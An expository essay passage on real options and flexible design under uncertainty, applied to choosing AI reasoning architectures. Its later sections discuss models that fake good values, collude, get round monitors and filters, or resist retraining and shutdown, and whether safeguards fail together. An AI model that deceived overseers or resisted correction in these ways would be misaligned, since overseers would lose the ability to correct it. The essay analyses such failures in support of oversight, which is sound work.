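A range, like the 12.5% threshold for revising Design A, lets people with different probability estimates agree on a design. At a price of 15, someone who estimates *p* at 25% and someone who estimates it at 55% should both choose F.

People who disagree widely about *p* can still choose the same design. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reports that forecasters' estimates of the worst risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If two people put *p* at 0.2% and 20%, they differ by the same factor, but both should build B. If they put it at 0.5% and 50%, they would disagree about the design as well.

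The three departments don't split the remaining probability equally, so their expected scores have to be calculated separately. Finance expects 76 from B and 75 from F. The safety team expects 71 from both A and F. The research team expects 60 from B and 59 from F. No department strictly prefers F, but none would lose more than one point by accepting it, whereas finance would lose 17 if the company built A. A flexible design can be a good compromise for people who will never agree on a forecast, but they still have to agree on the scores. The scores here, including F's 15-point penalty, are made up.

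### A parking garage and a satellite network

Engineers have made the same calculation for real structures, with prices in dollars. de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, studied a multi-storey car park based on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. The forecast was for drivers to want 750 spaces on opening day and about 1,700 by year 20. Each floor holds 200 cars and each occupied space earns $10,000 a year. If the forecast were certain, the best design would have six floors and a net present value of $6.24 million. (Net present value is income minus costs, with later sums counting for less. The study discounted them by 12% a year.)

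The study then simulated 2,000 scenarios in which demand differed from the forecast by up to 50% and also fluctuated from year to year. The expected value of the six-floor garage fell to $2.87 million. A full garage can't earn more when demand exceeds the forecast, but land and upkeep still cost money when it is half empty, so the gains from high demand don't offset the losses from low demand. A five-floor garage had a slightly higher expected value of $2.94 million.

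The flexible design has four floors and columns strong enough to carry more. The columns add 5% to the initial construction cost, and the owners build another floor whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| | Six floors, fixed | Four floors, expandable |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | $22.74 million | $14.48 million |
| Expected net present value | $2.87 million | $5.12 million |
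| Near-worst result | −$24.68 million | −$12.62 million |
| Near-best result | $13.78 million | $14.80 million |

de Neufville and colleagues put the value of flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between the two expected values. Against the five-floor garage, which is the fairer rival because it also allows for uncertainty, the gain is $2.18 million. Part of this comes from postponing expenses at a high discount rate and would exist even if demand were fairly predictable. Still, the flexible garage costs about a third less to begin with, which is a useful correction to the idea that flexibility always means paying more up front. Its owners pay extra for the columns but save far more by starting small.

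Satellite networks are a larger example. Iridium, a satellite telephone company founded by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites before it knew how many people would subscribe. It began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. In 2004 Olivier de Weck, Richard de Neufville and Mathieu Chaize examined building such networks in stages, also the subject of Chaize (2003), a master's thesis at MIT. An operator would launch a smaller network first. If enough customers appeared, it would launch more satellites and move the existing ones into new orbits to fit the larger pattern. According to de Neufville and colleagues, the 2004 study showed that proper staging could bring improvements of around 30%.

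This would have cut Iridium's losses, but it wouldn't have brought in customers. Starting with few satellites may also mean poor service everywhere, whereas the garage's first four floors work well without a fifth. Science Trends' *A New Cost-Effective Deployment Strategy For Satellite Constellations* explains that global staging suits a market where demand is evenly spread and customers will tolerate weak service at first. Real demand is concentrated in places such as Europe and the United States, and customers with other choices may not accept weak service.

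Both results come from simulations in which the operator sees demand clearly and expands when it should, so a real owner's gain is less certain. An AI developer can add computing capacity in stages, much as the garage's owner adds floors, but it can't train part of an architecture and wait to see demand before training the rest. To stay flexible about architecture, it has to prepare more than one design or build with parts it can replace separately.

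### Menus for futures that nobody has listed

In the garage study, it was possible to list what might go wrong because the only important unknown was the number of cars. A company worried about unawareness can't make such a list. It may still feel better off having both A and B available, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, shows how to make sense of that feeling.

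Kreps considers a person who picks a menu now and will choose one item from it later. If a diner knew she would want steak, a menu of steak and salad would be as good to her as a menu of steak alone. If she strictly prefers the longer menu to either item alone, she is behaving as though she might want either.

His theorem covers a finite set of options and a person who ranks all the menus consistently. It needs two further conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu made from the same items. And if adding certain items to a menu gains nothing, adding them must still gain nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if using a set S of "states" and a score U for each item in each state, with

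V(menu) = sum over s in S of [max over b in the menu of U(b, s)]

Each state here is a way of valuing the items, and the person does not need to know what would cause it. Kreps therefore suggested in 1992 that the theorem could represent contingencies that a person cannot list. The company does not have to guess which scandal, discovery or lawsuit might make readable text more valuable than cheap reasoning. With two designs, either A turns out better, B does, or they tie. If the company thinks there is at least a 10% chance that A will, for whatever reason, turn out 40 points better than B, then being able to switch from B to A is worth at least 4 points.

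Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, found this interpretation attractive but saw a problem in the original theorem. Suppose a person prefers longer menus, so that with three items, any two are better than any one. This preference fits a set of states in which her later preferences always include a tie, but it fits a completely different set with no ties equally well. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices what she thinks might happen. Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries over the items and assuming that her later choices follow expected utility. Only one set of states then fits. They leave open whether someone who can foresee every possible payoff really faces anything unforeseen.

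The theorem also describes a preference without recommending it, so a company could satisfy all of Kreps's conditions and still pay far too much for flexibility. A longer menu doesn't help if none of its options suits the requirements the company ends up with.

### Options that the company won't use

An engineering course on MIT OpenCourseWare calls flexibility that nobody turns out to need "money down the drain". This is a little harsh, since flexibility, like fire insurance, can be worth buying even if it is never used. The waste is easier to avoid when the company can predict it. If it is confident that *p* is 5%, it should build B and save the 15 points.

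A company can also fail to use an option it has and needs. Suppose the company treats B as its default under Design F, and when future 2 arrives, its managers switch to A only half the time. In the other half, they stay with B because they have spent a year defending it or have promised customers low prices. F then scores 75 in future 2 if they switch and 5 if they don't, for an average of 40. This lowers F's overall average to 56.7, which is worse than building B. F is worth choosing over B only if the managers switch at least 64% of the time when they should.

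Some evidence suggests that firms use their options sensibly. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines invested in new capacity, and found that the theory explained the timing and size of the investments well. But mine owners can check the price of copper every day, while AI companies have no comparable measure of how much society needs readable AI reasoning. They will therefore find it harder to tell when to switch and easier to put it off.

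### Rivals who move first

A company loses more by waiting when a competitor can take the opportunity in the meantime. With equal weights, F beats B by 8.3 points, so B becomes the better choice if the delay loses the company customers worth more than that. The company should count this loss from the start, because the 15 points for flexibility may otherwise cover only the engineering. It should also ask whether the loss falls on the company alone. If a rival gets the same customers, society may lose nothing from the delay, and a regulator could reasonably value waiting more than any one company does.

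Giving up an option is sometimes better than keeping it, even when keeping it is free. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer a smaller menu because commitment has strategic value, because they want to avoid temptation, or because a long menu is hard to think about. For example, a company that has Design B ready to sell may have trouble persuading outside auditors to build tools for reading Design A's text, since the text could disappear next year. A binding promise to keep the text would reduce that risk for the auditors and for anyone else who relies on the company's current choice.

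### Better information can favour a larger commitment

A company that expects to learn a lot next year should sometimes, but not always, commit itself to less this year. Epstein (1980) shows this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* by comparing two situations that begin with the same uncertainty but differ in how much the decision-maker will learn before the next choice.

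If the irreversible step is all or nothing, better information raises the value of keeping the choice open, or at least doesn't lower it, and does nothing for someone who has already committed. As one would expect, the prospect of learning more never weakens the case for waiting. The same is true for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner will learn before the second round of building, the less land it makes sense to pave in the first.

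For saving, by contrast, the effect of better information depends on a person's aversion to risk. Epstein considers a person who spreads consumption over three periods and will learn something in the second about the return on later savings. Consumption is irreversible because money already spent cannot be saved. Better information lets the person make better use of whatever wealth is left, which is a reason to save more. It also means that the same savings will provide a better future, which is a reason to spend more now. With the utility function *w*^(1−α)/(1−α), where *w* is the amount consumed and α measures aversion to risk, better information increases first-period saving if α is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if α is 1.

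Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that orders machines before it hires workers. If the firm will know more about the selling price when it hires, it may order more machines or fewer, depending on its technology. An AI company buying chips could be in this position. Suppose it expects to learn next year which of two kinds of reasoning works better, and the same chips can run either. That knowledge would make the chips more productive, so the company might sensibly buy more of them now, even though it can't return them.

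*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the natural view and argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. For example, it holds whenever information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible. That is plainly true of the choice between B and F, because a company that has already built B can't act on the news that a law has passed. The paper acknowledges that the effect can fail, in particular when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. A company should therefore be careful with the slogan "we'll know more later, so commit to less now" when deciding how much to buy, not just whether to commit.

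### Learning by waiting and learning by use

All these calculations assume that information arrives while the company waits. This is true of some information, such as whether a legislature has passed a bill, but the company may never find out how customers would misuse a looped model if nobody releases one.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the economic case for slower adoption. They model a technology such as generative AI that could raise productivity in many sectors but also carries a risk of misuse, and assume that society can learn about the risk over time. In their model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Firms won't choose the right pace on their own if they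 ignore damage to other people. Quartz described the paper's tentative policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the conclusion depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by seeing AI in use, delay postpones the knowledge as well as the harm. Faster adoption would then generally be better, because it reveals problems sooner and lets people react.

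A small example shows what each side has to assume. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case full use is worth 10 a year, and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case full use does 60 a year in damage. The expected value of a year's full use is −4, so nobody should release the system without more information. Suppose also that any release, or a good enough test, reveals whether the system is harmless by the end of the first year.

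| What the company does in year 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and learns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits while tests reveal the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Releases to 5% of users | −0.2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Releases to everyone | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| Releases to 5%, but any damage spreads to everyone | −11.6 | 8 | −3.6 |

Gans's argument is strong against the first row, because even full release is better than a delay in which nobody learns anything. But a limited release does nearly twice as well as a full one, and testing does slightly better still if it works, so learning by use is not by itself a reason to hurry. The last row is the most important for AI safety. If a small release can cause the full damage, as a system that copies itself or helps someone make a weapon might, the risk of harm outweighs the value of the information.

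Some harms take much more use to reveal than others. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it, and the company would need around three million for a 95% chance. Gans has a good case for wide release when faults are rare and do limited damage, provided the company watches for them and can withdraw the system. Acemoglu and Lensman's slower path is safer for faults that testers can provoke deliberately or that nobody could contain.

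A regulator may not know which kind of fault it faces or how a developer will learn about it. *Robust Technology Regulation* looks for rules with the best guaranteed result for the regulator, however the developer learns. It connects these rules with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology under supervision. The rules are meant to keep developers as responsive as possible to bad news, so that a developer stops when it becomes pessimistic enough to want to, which is also when the regulator would want it to stop. The rules help much less when a developer stays optimistic because it hasn't noticed the harm.

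## Keeping alternatives alive: parallel development and replaceable parts

Design F in the earlier example kept both written and latent reasoning available, but lost 15 points by doing so. A company has two main ways to keep a choice open like this. It can develop several designs at once and drop the weaker ones as it learns more, or it can build a single system from parts that can be replaced separately. Both methods lose much of their value when the designs or parts depend on each other more than they seem to, which is often the case in AI.

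### Nelson's argument for parallel prototypes

In the 1950s, economists at RAND criticised the US Air Force for trying to specify a whole weapon before development began. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that running several projects during the early, cheap stages is often more efficient. He thought this suited cases where the technical advance is large, the best approach is unknown, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

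*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has found one.

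| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

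The second prototype costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average, because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64% and a good design saves $50 million. The third saves only $7.2 million on average, so it is worth building only if the Air Force also values the time saved.

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared parallel prototypes with a single one, when the Air Force could also build one, abandon it if it proved poor, and try another. This strategy is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. It beats every parallel strategy when a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

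A developer can mix the two approaches by testing a few designs in each of several rounds. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project had a 5% chance of success and the developer wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. Under the cheapest schedule, the developer ran 6 projects in the first round and 17 in the last, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

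AI developers can apply this fairly easily to running costs. Small versions of Designs A, B and C would cost little compared with a full training run, and might soon show whether internal loops save as much money as their supporters claim. If they don't, the company can drop Design B. But developers may learn very little from a small model about whether a much more capable one will still write informative text. If an early test can't distinguish good designs from poor ones, each extra prototype adds expense without helping the company choose. The company should therefore be slower to drop a design for poor oversight results in small models than for high running costs in them.

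### The Manhattan Project

Nelson's main historical example was the Manhattan Project. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) re-examines the project and finds that its managers did more than choose among competing designs.

In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists how accurately they had estimated the amount of material needed for each bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%, but they told him the estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

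Scientists had identified two suitable materials. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood, but it makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium was easier to separate chemically, but scientists knew almost nothing about it. The project pursued both. It built plants for two methods of separating uranium, and the Los Alamos laboratory worked on more than one kind of bomb. The first priority was the "gun", which fires one piece of material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a core of material.

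By the summer of 1944 the project was in serious trouble. Spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without being struck, was five times as frequent in the first reactor-made plutonium as in earlier samples from a cyclotron. In a gun-type bomb, this would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. The gun still seemed likely to work with uranium, but neither separation method was enriching uranium enough.

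Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Groves also added a third separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had initially rejected as less promising. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer saw that its output could feed the other plants. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed that the best process was to pass uranium through all three methods in turn. The project ended up using both materials and both bomb designs, with a uranium gun bomb at Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb at Nagasaki.

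Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can also move resources between them, combine them and add new ones. They can also stop a project in a way that lets them restart it. When Oppenheimer wound down work on the plutonium gun, he told Groves that the measurements might be wrong, so for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart the work with a delay of no more than a month. A company that stops work on Design A may later find that it can't resume it in practice. To reduce that risk, it could set a similar limit, for example by keeping enough of the data, software and staff to resume within three months.

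The Manhattan Project is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. It also had almost unlimited money. Lenfle argues that this doesn't limit his findings, since it let the managers try many strategies, but a company with a fixed budget would have had to abandon some of them. Even with that money, the project stopped some work that later proved useful. As Scherer notes, it cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942, and centrifuges later became poorer countries' preferred method for enriching uranium.

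### When alternatives fail together

Implosion was a good backup because it could work despite the problem that ruined the plutonium gun. It brought the material together so fast that stray fissions mattered much less. Another gun with a slightly different barrel would have failed for the same reason as the first.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company develops three designs, each with a 40% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

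1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that something makes all three fail together, and each design still has a 40% chance of success overall. When the shared problem doesn't occur, each design must succeed with probability 0.4 / 0.7, or 4/7, and fail with probability 3/7. The chance that at least one works is

0.7 × [1 − (3/7)³] ≈ 64%

Two independent designs would give the same 64%, so the company gained nothing by paying for a third. More designs of the same kind would not help much, because the total can never exceed 70%.

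In this example, a third design without the shared problem would be as useful as another 40% design even if its own chance of success were only about 17%. The same correlation would also weaken Nelson's case. If there is a 30% chance that all the fighter designs are poor, a second prototype raises the chance of finding a good one from 40% to 57%. The average saving is then about $8.6 million, which is less than the second prototype costs.

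Programs written by AI models tend to fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had many programmers write software to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies that used AI models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and found substantial shared failure. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems, and found that combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

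Both studies found that using different models helps, but the models' failures are still far from independent. Neither study has been peer reviewed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a company may get less useful second opinions from a rival's model each year.

Scherer found that parallel projects are more valuable when the teams learn from each other, and Los Alamos held a weekly meeting partly for this purpose. But managers who have teams share all their data and early conclusions may accidentally lead them to make the same mistakes. A company could reasonably let its teams exchange results while each team chooses its own test data.

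### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

AI companies often use several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update on technical safeguards, says that current techniques are all flawed but that layers of them can offer much stronger protection. This depends on the techniques having different flaws.

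Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making a model behave well:

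- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI to give the ratings, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
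- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a better system on the combined results.

For each technique, they ask whether any of seven conditions could make it fail. They base their answers on argument and published research, not new experiments. In the table, "yes" means they think the condition could make the technique fail.

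| Condition | Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost for safety | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| The model learns early in training to fake good values | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
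| AI systems collude | Yes, except human feedback | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques in the first column are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly all the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but private companies are unlikely to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might. They also recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have mostly different weaknesses.

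The general warning seems right, but the table's individual entries are less reliable. For instance, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, while the text says it may be prone to both. The text also treats extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory and uncertain, and a company shouldn't choose one technique over another because it has an extra "no" in the table.

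Their favoured pair, debate and representation engineering, might also fail together. Debate could catch a deceptive model that representation engineering misses, and representation engineering could still work if the debaters collude. But a model that hides its real goals would have a reason to collude, so both conditions could plausibly occur at once. A table that considers one condition at a time can't show how well a pair copes with two.

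Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but an earlier blog post, *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), anticipates part of the argument. It accepts that a powerful enough system might break every defence at once, but replies that the system will not know exactly which defences its developers use. That is a good reason to keep some tests secret, but it is less reassuring about published techniques, which a model may have read about in training, and it doesn't help when safeguards fail together without anyone attacking them. For example, if three of Design A's safeguards all read the model's text, future 3 will disable all three whether or not the model knows about them.

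Dung and Mai also leave out methods that monitor or restrict a model after training, which they call promising additions, so their results do not show that all of a company's safeguards will fail together. They point out that a company can keep a technique in reserve. It is not yet clear whether current training will lead models to resist being shut down, but if it does, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

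### Hiding the decisions likely to change

The Manhattan Project could combine its three separation methods because each took in uranium and put out more highly enriched uranium. Each plant could use the previous plant's output regardless of the method that produced it. Software engineers try to get the same benefit by dividing programs into modules, parts that connect only through a defined interface.

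Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that where engineers draw the boundaries between modules matters a great deal. His example is a small program that makes an index. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then sorts all the results alphabetically. From "cats eat fish" it would also produce "eat fish cats" and "fish cats eat".

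Most programmers of the time would have made each step a module, with one reading the text, one rearranging it, one sorting it and one printing it. These modules all work directly on the stored text, so they all depend on its storage format. Parnas instead had a single module handle storage. The others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five, and contain no information about where that letter is stored. If engineers later change the storage format, they have to rewrite every module in the first design but only the storage module in Parnas's.

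His rule, called information hiding, is to put each decision that is likely to change in its own module and hide that decision from the rest of the system. A company that has listed its vulnerable assumptions already knows many of the decisions it should hide.

For example, the company could offer customers an audit service instead of the reasoning itself. The service would take an agent's action and return a risk score with supporting evidence. It might use the written reasoning at first and measurements of internal states later, so customers could keep the same auditing tools if the company switched between Designs A and B.

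But customers would then have to trust the company's score, and an auditor may want to see what the service hides. Information hiding works well in ordinary software because a user can usually check whether an answer is right without knowing how the program found it. An outside auditor often can't check a risk score this way. The company could reduce the problem by letting some auditors inspect the underlying evidence, but those auditors would then depend again on the form of that evidence.

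### Modules as options

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark treat each module as an option. Engineers can try a new version of one part and keep whichever version is better, without putting the rest of the system at risk. Their main example is the computer industry after 1964, when IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers with parts designed to work together across different models.

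Suppose a company redesigns two parts of a system, and each new part is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than the old one. If the parts are inseparable, the company must accept both or neither. It gains 20 points when both are better, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise, so the average gain is 5. If the parts are separate, the company can keep only the new parts that are better. Each part then adds 5 points on average, for a total of 10.

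Baldwin and Clark derive a more general version for a design divided into *j* equal, independent modules. If the possible results follow a bell curve, running one experiment on each module is worth √*j* times as much as running one on the whole design. Four modules double the value and nine triple it, before subtracting the cost of the experiments and of making the modules fit together.

As with parallel designs, the benefit depends on how independent the parts' results are. If the two new parts are always both better or both worse, the company gains 10 points on average whether or not it can adopt them separately, so it has no reason to pay for the interface.

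The US Air Force has also considered dividing its systems this way. *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (Drezner and Simpson, 2017) describes separately developing the core parts of a weapon system, such as its software architecture and the applications that run on it. New applications can then enter use without waiting for a new architecture.

### The costs of dividing a system

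An interface usually makes a system slower or less capable. Parnas's second program would have wasted much of its time passing requests between modules if implemented in the obvious way. He suggested keeping the modules separate for the people who write the program and merging them in the version that runs. That works when a tool can merge them automatically, but the running system loses any advantage of having separate parts. In the two-part example, the company should accept the interface only if it lowers performance by less than 5 points.

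OpenAI's voice assistants show how much speed and information a system built from replaceable parts can lose. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said its earlier voice mode had used three models in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. The second model received only text, without the speaker's tone or any background noise, and when that model was GPT-4, the average delay was 5.4 seconds. GPT-4o did the whole task with one model and responded in about a third of a second on average. But with three models, OpenAI could have replaced only the transcriber, and anyone checking the system could have read the exact text passed between the models.

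Engineers can also put a boundary in the wrong place, as Parnas admitted he had done. He specified that his rearranging module would supply the lines in a particular order. No other module needed that order, and requiring it ruled out a version that would have produced the lines alphabetically from the start. A company could make a similar mistake by promising customers "the model's full reasoning in text" if they only need to know why an agent spent their money.

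Large neural networks are especially hard to divide because developers train them end to end, adjusting all the internal numbers together to improve the final result. This process does not keep each ability in one place. Some models contain separate groups of numbers called experts, but developers train these together, so swapping one for an expert from another model would generally not work. Developers can attach small sets of extra numbers, called adapters, to change a model's behaviour, but each adapter normally suits only the model it was trained with.

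A change inside a network can therefore spread in ways that a change inside one of Parnas's modules should not. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly across a wide range of unrelated subjects. So a developer who retrains a model to meet a new requirement should repeat the tests for the old ones.

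### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers can't easily divide a model into replaceable parts, so the most useful boundary is often the one between the model and the rest of the system. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or put a separate filter between the model and the user. It can also limit an agent's permissions and add a monitor to check its actions.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, are quicker to replace and easier to test than behaviour trained into it. The company can test a filter separately to measure what it catches, but it may struggle to tell which part of the training made a model refuse a request.

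But an outside safeguard can check only what goes into and out of the model. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss a harmful project spread over fifty innocent-looking requests, whereas the model might detect it from the whole conversation. Filters also add cost and delay to every request and sometimes block legitimate work. If a company releases a model for others to run on their own computers, users can leave the filter out. They can also remove many trained-in refusals with further training, but that takes more effort.

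*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, argues that developers shouldn't treat these methods as substitutes for one another. Checking an agent's final action cannot fully repair the damage if someone has tampered with the information it receives, and reliable information won't stop an agent from making a dangerous plan. The survey recommends protection at most or all stages.

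That is sound advice as long as the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of harmful requests, and a filter misses 10% of harmful requests overall. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. But if the filter misses half of the requests that the model wrongly accepts, 5% get past both. This could easily happen when the company builds the filter from a smaller version of the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that a model used as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it.

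The company can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from another developer, or safeguards that aren't AI models. A rule that an agent can't transfer more than $1,000 without a person's approval doesn't depend on anyone understanding the agent's reasoning. However, such a rule covers only harms that somebody thought of, and the agent may find a way around it. The company should measure how often its safeguards fail together on the same test cases, because separate failure rates can make the whole system look much safer than it is.

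### Acceptance of correction as an option

All these plans assume that developers will be able to change the design later, which would no longer be true if a capable system resisted retraining or shutdown. Developers keep the option to fix their mistakes when the system accepts correction.

Anthropic makes this case in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The company argues that training is still imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Until people can reliably check a model's values, they need to be able to find and correct these faults. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, for now, not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when its broader ethical judgement would favour doing so.

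Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to prevent people from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic concedes that this restriction could lead to a bad result in a case where resisting would have been right. It accepts that risk because nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model that resists has good reasons.

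A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *q* be the probability that a model's values are seriously flawed, and suppose that correcting them would avoid a loss of 100. If the values are good, accepting correction costs 5 on average, because people will sometimes "correct" a model that was right. If overseers notice a flaw and act on it a fraction *r* of the time, accepting correction is worthwhile when

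100*qr* > 5(1 − *q*)

If overseers always notice faults, *q* has to be above about 5%. If they notice half the time, it has to be above 9%, and if they notice only a tenth of the time, above 33%. The case for accepting correction is therefore weaker when people can't see the faults. A company that chose Design B would need some other way for overseers to discover them, or it would rarely know when to use its option to correct the system.

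One objection is that the people who control the model may misuse this option. A government or a company's managers could more easily turn a well-behaved model to harmful ends if it accepted every correction. The constitution partly answers this by limiting the priority to legitimate oversight. If the usual chain of authority has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model, Claude should stop helping, but it still should not resist being shut down or retrained. A thief could therefore retrain the model to be more cooperative. Preventing this requires security and controls on who may order a change, such as approval from several people.

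Another objection is that accepting correction is itself a safeguard instilled by training. A model that had learned to fake good values could fake this acceptance too, and would appear cooperative until resistance was likely to succeed. The safeguard may therefore fail when developers need it most. So developers also need a way to shut the model down that doesn't rely on its cooperation, and they should test this method while the model is too weak to interfere.

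## Deciding in advance what evidence will change the design

A company that keeps both written and latent reasoning available still has to notice when to switch, and its managers may be reluctant to switch. In the earlier example, the flexible Design F was a better choice than Design B only if managers switched in at least 64% of the cases where they should. They are more likely to do so if they agree beforehand what to watch, which result would make them act, and what they would do.

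### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, developed a method for making such agreements. Part of it comes from Dutch water planning, where officials had based their strategies on one set of climate scenarios and had to update them all when new scenarios came out in 2006. Marchau and colleagues explain that planners using the method first work out the conditions under which a policy would fail, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. If a sea wall can cope with a one-metre rise in sea level, new scenarios may change the estimate of when it will become too low, but not the rise it can cope with.

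An action is something the planners can do, such as raising the wall, and its tipping point is the condition beyond which it no longer meets their objectives. A pathway is a series of actions, each taking over before the previous one reaches its tipping point. A signpost is a quantity the planners watch over time, and a trigger is the level at which they start the next action. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because the next action takes time to prepare.

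Marchau and colleagues illustrate this with the Waas, an invented river where low water stops ships for 29 days in an average year. The planners want no more than about seven days. They simulate four actions from the year 2000 in 30 futures across three climate scenarios. The dates below are medians for the scenario with the driest summers.

| Action | Cost | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|---|
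| Medium-sized ships | €40 million | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2082 |
| Large-scale dredging | €180,000–220,000 a year | After 2100 |
| Small ships | €40 million | After 2100 |

Small ships or large-scale dredging would solve the problem for the whole century, but they cost far more and might turn out to be unnecessary. The preferred plan is to start with small-scale dredging and monitor low flows. If the dredging stops being enough, the planners can dredge more, switch to small ships, or add medium-sized ships. Medium-sized ships fail almost immediately on their own, but combining them with small-scale dredging works until the end of the century, so a planner who discarded every action that fails by itself would have missed this option.

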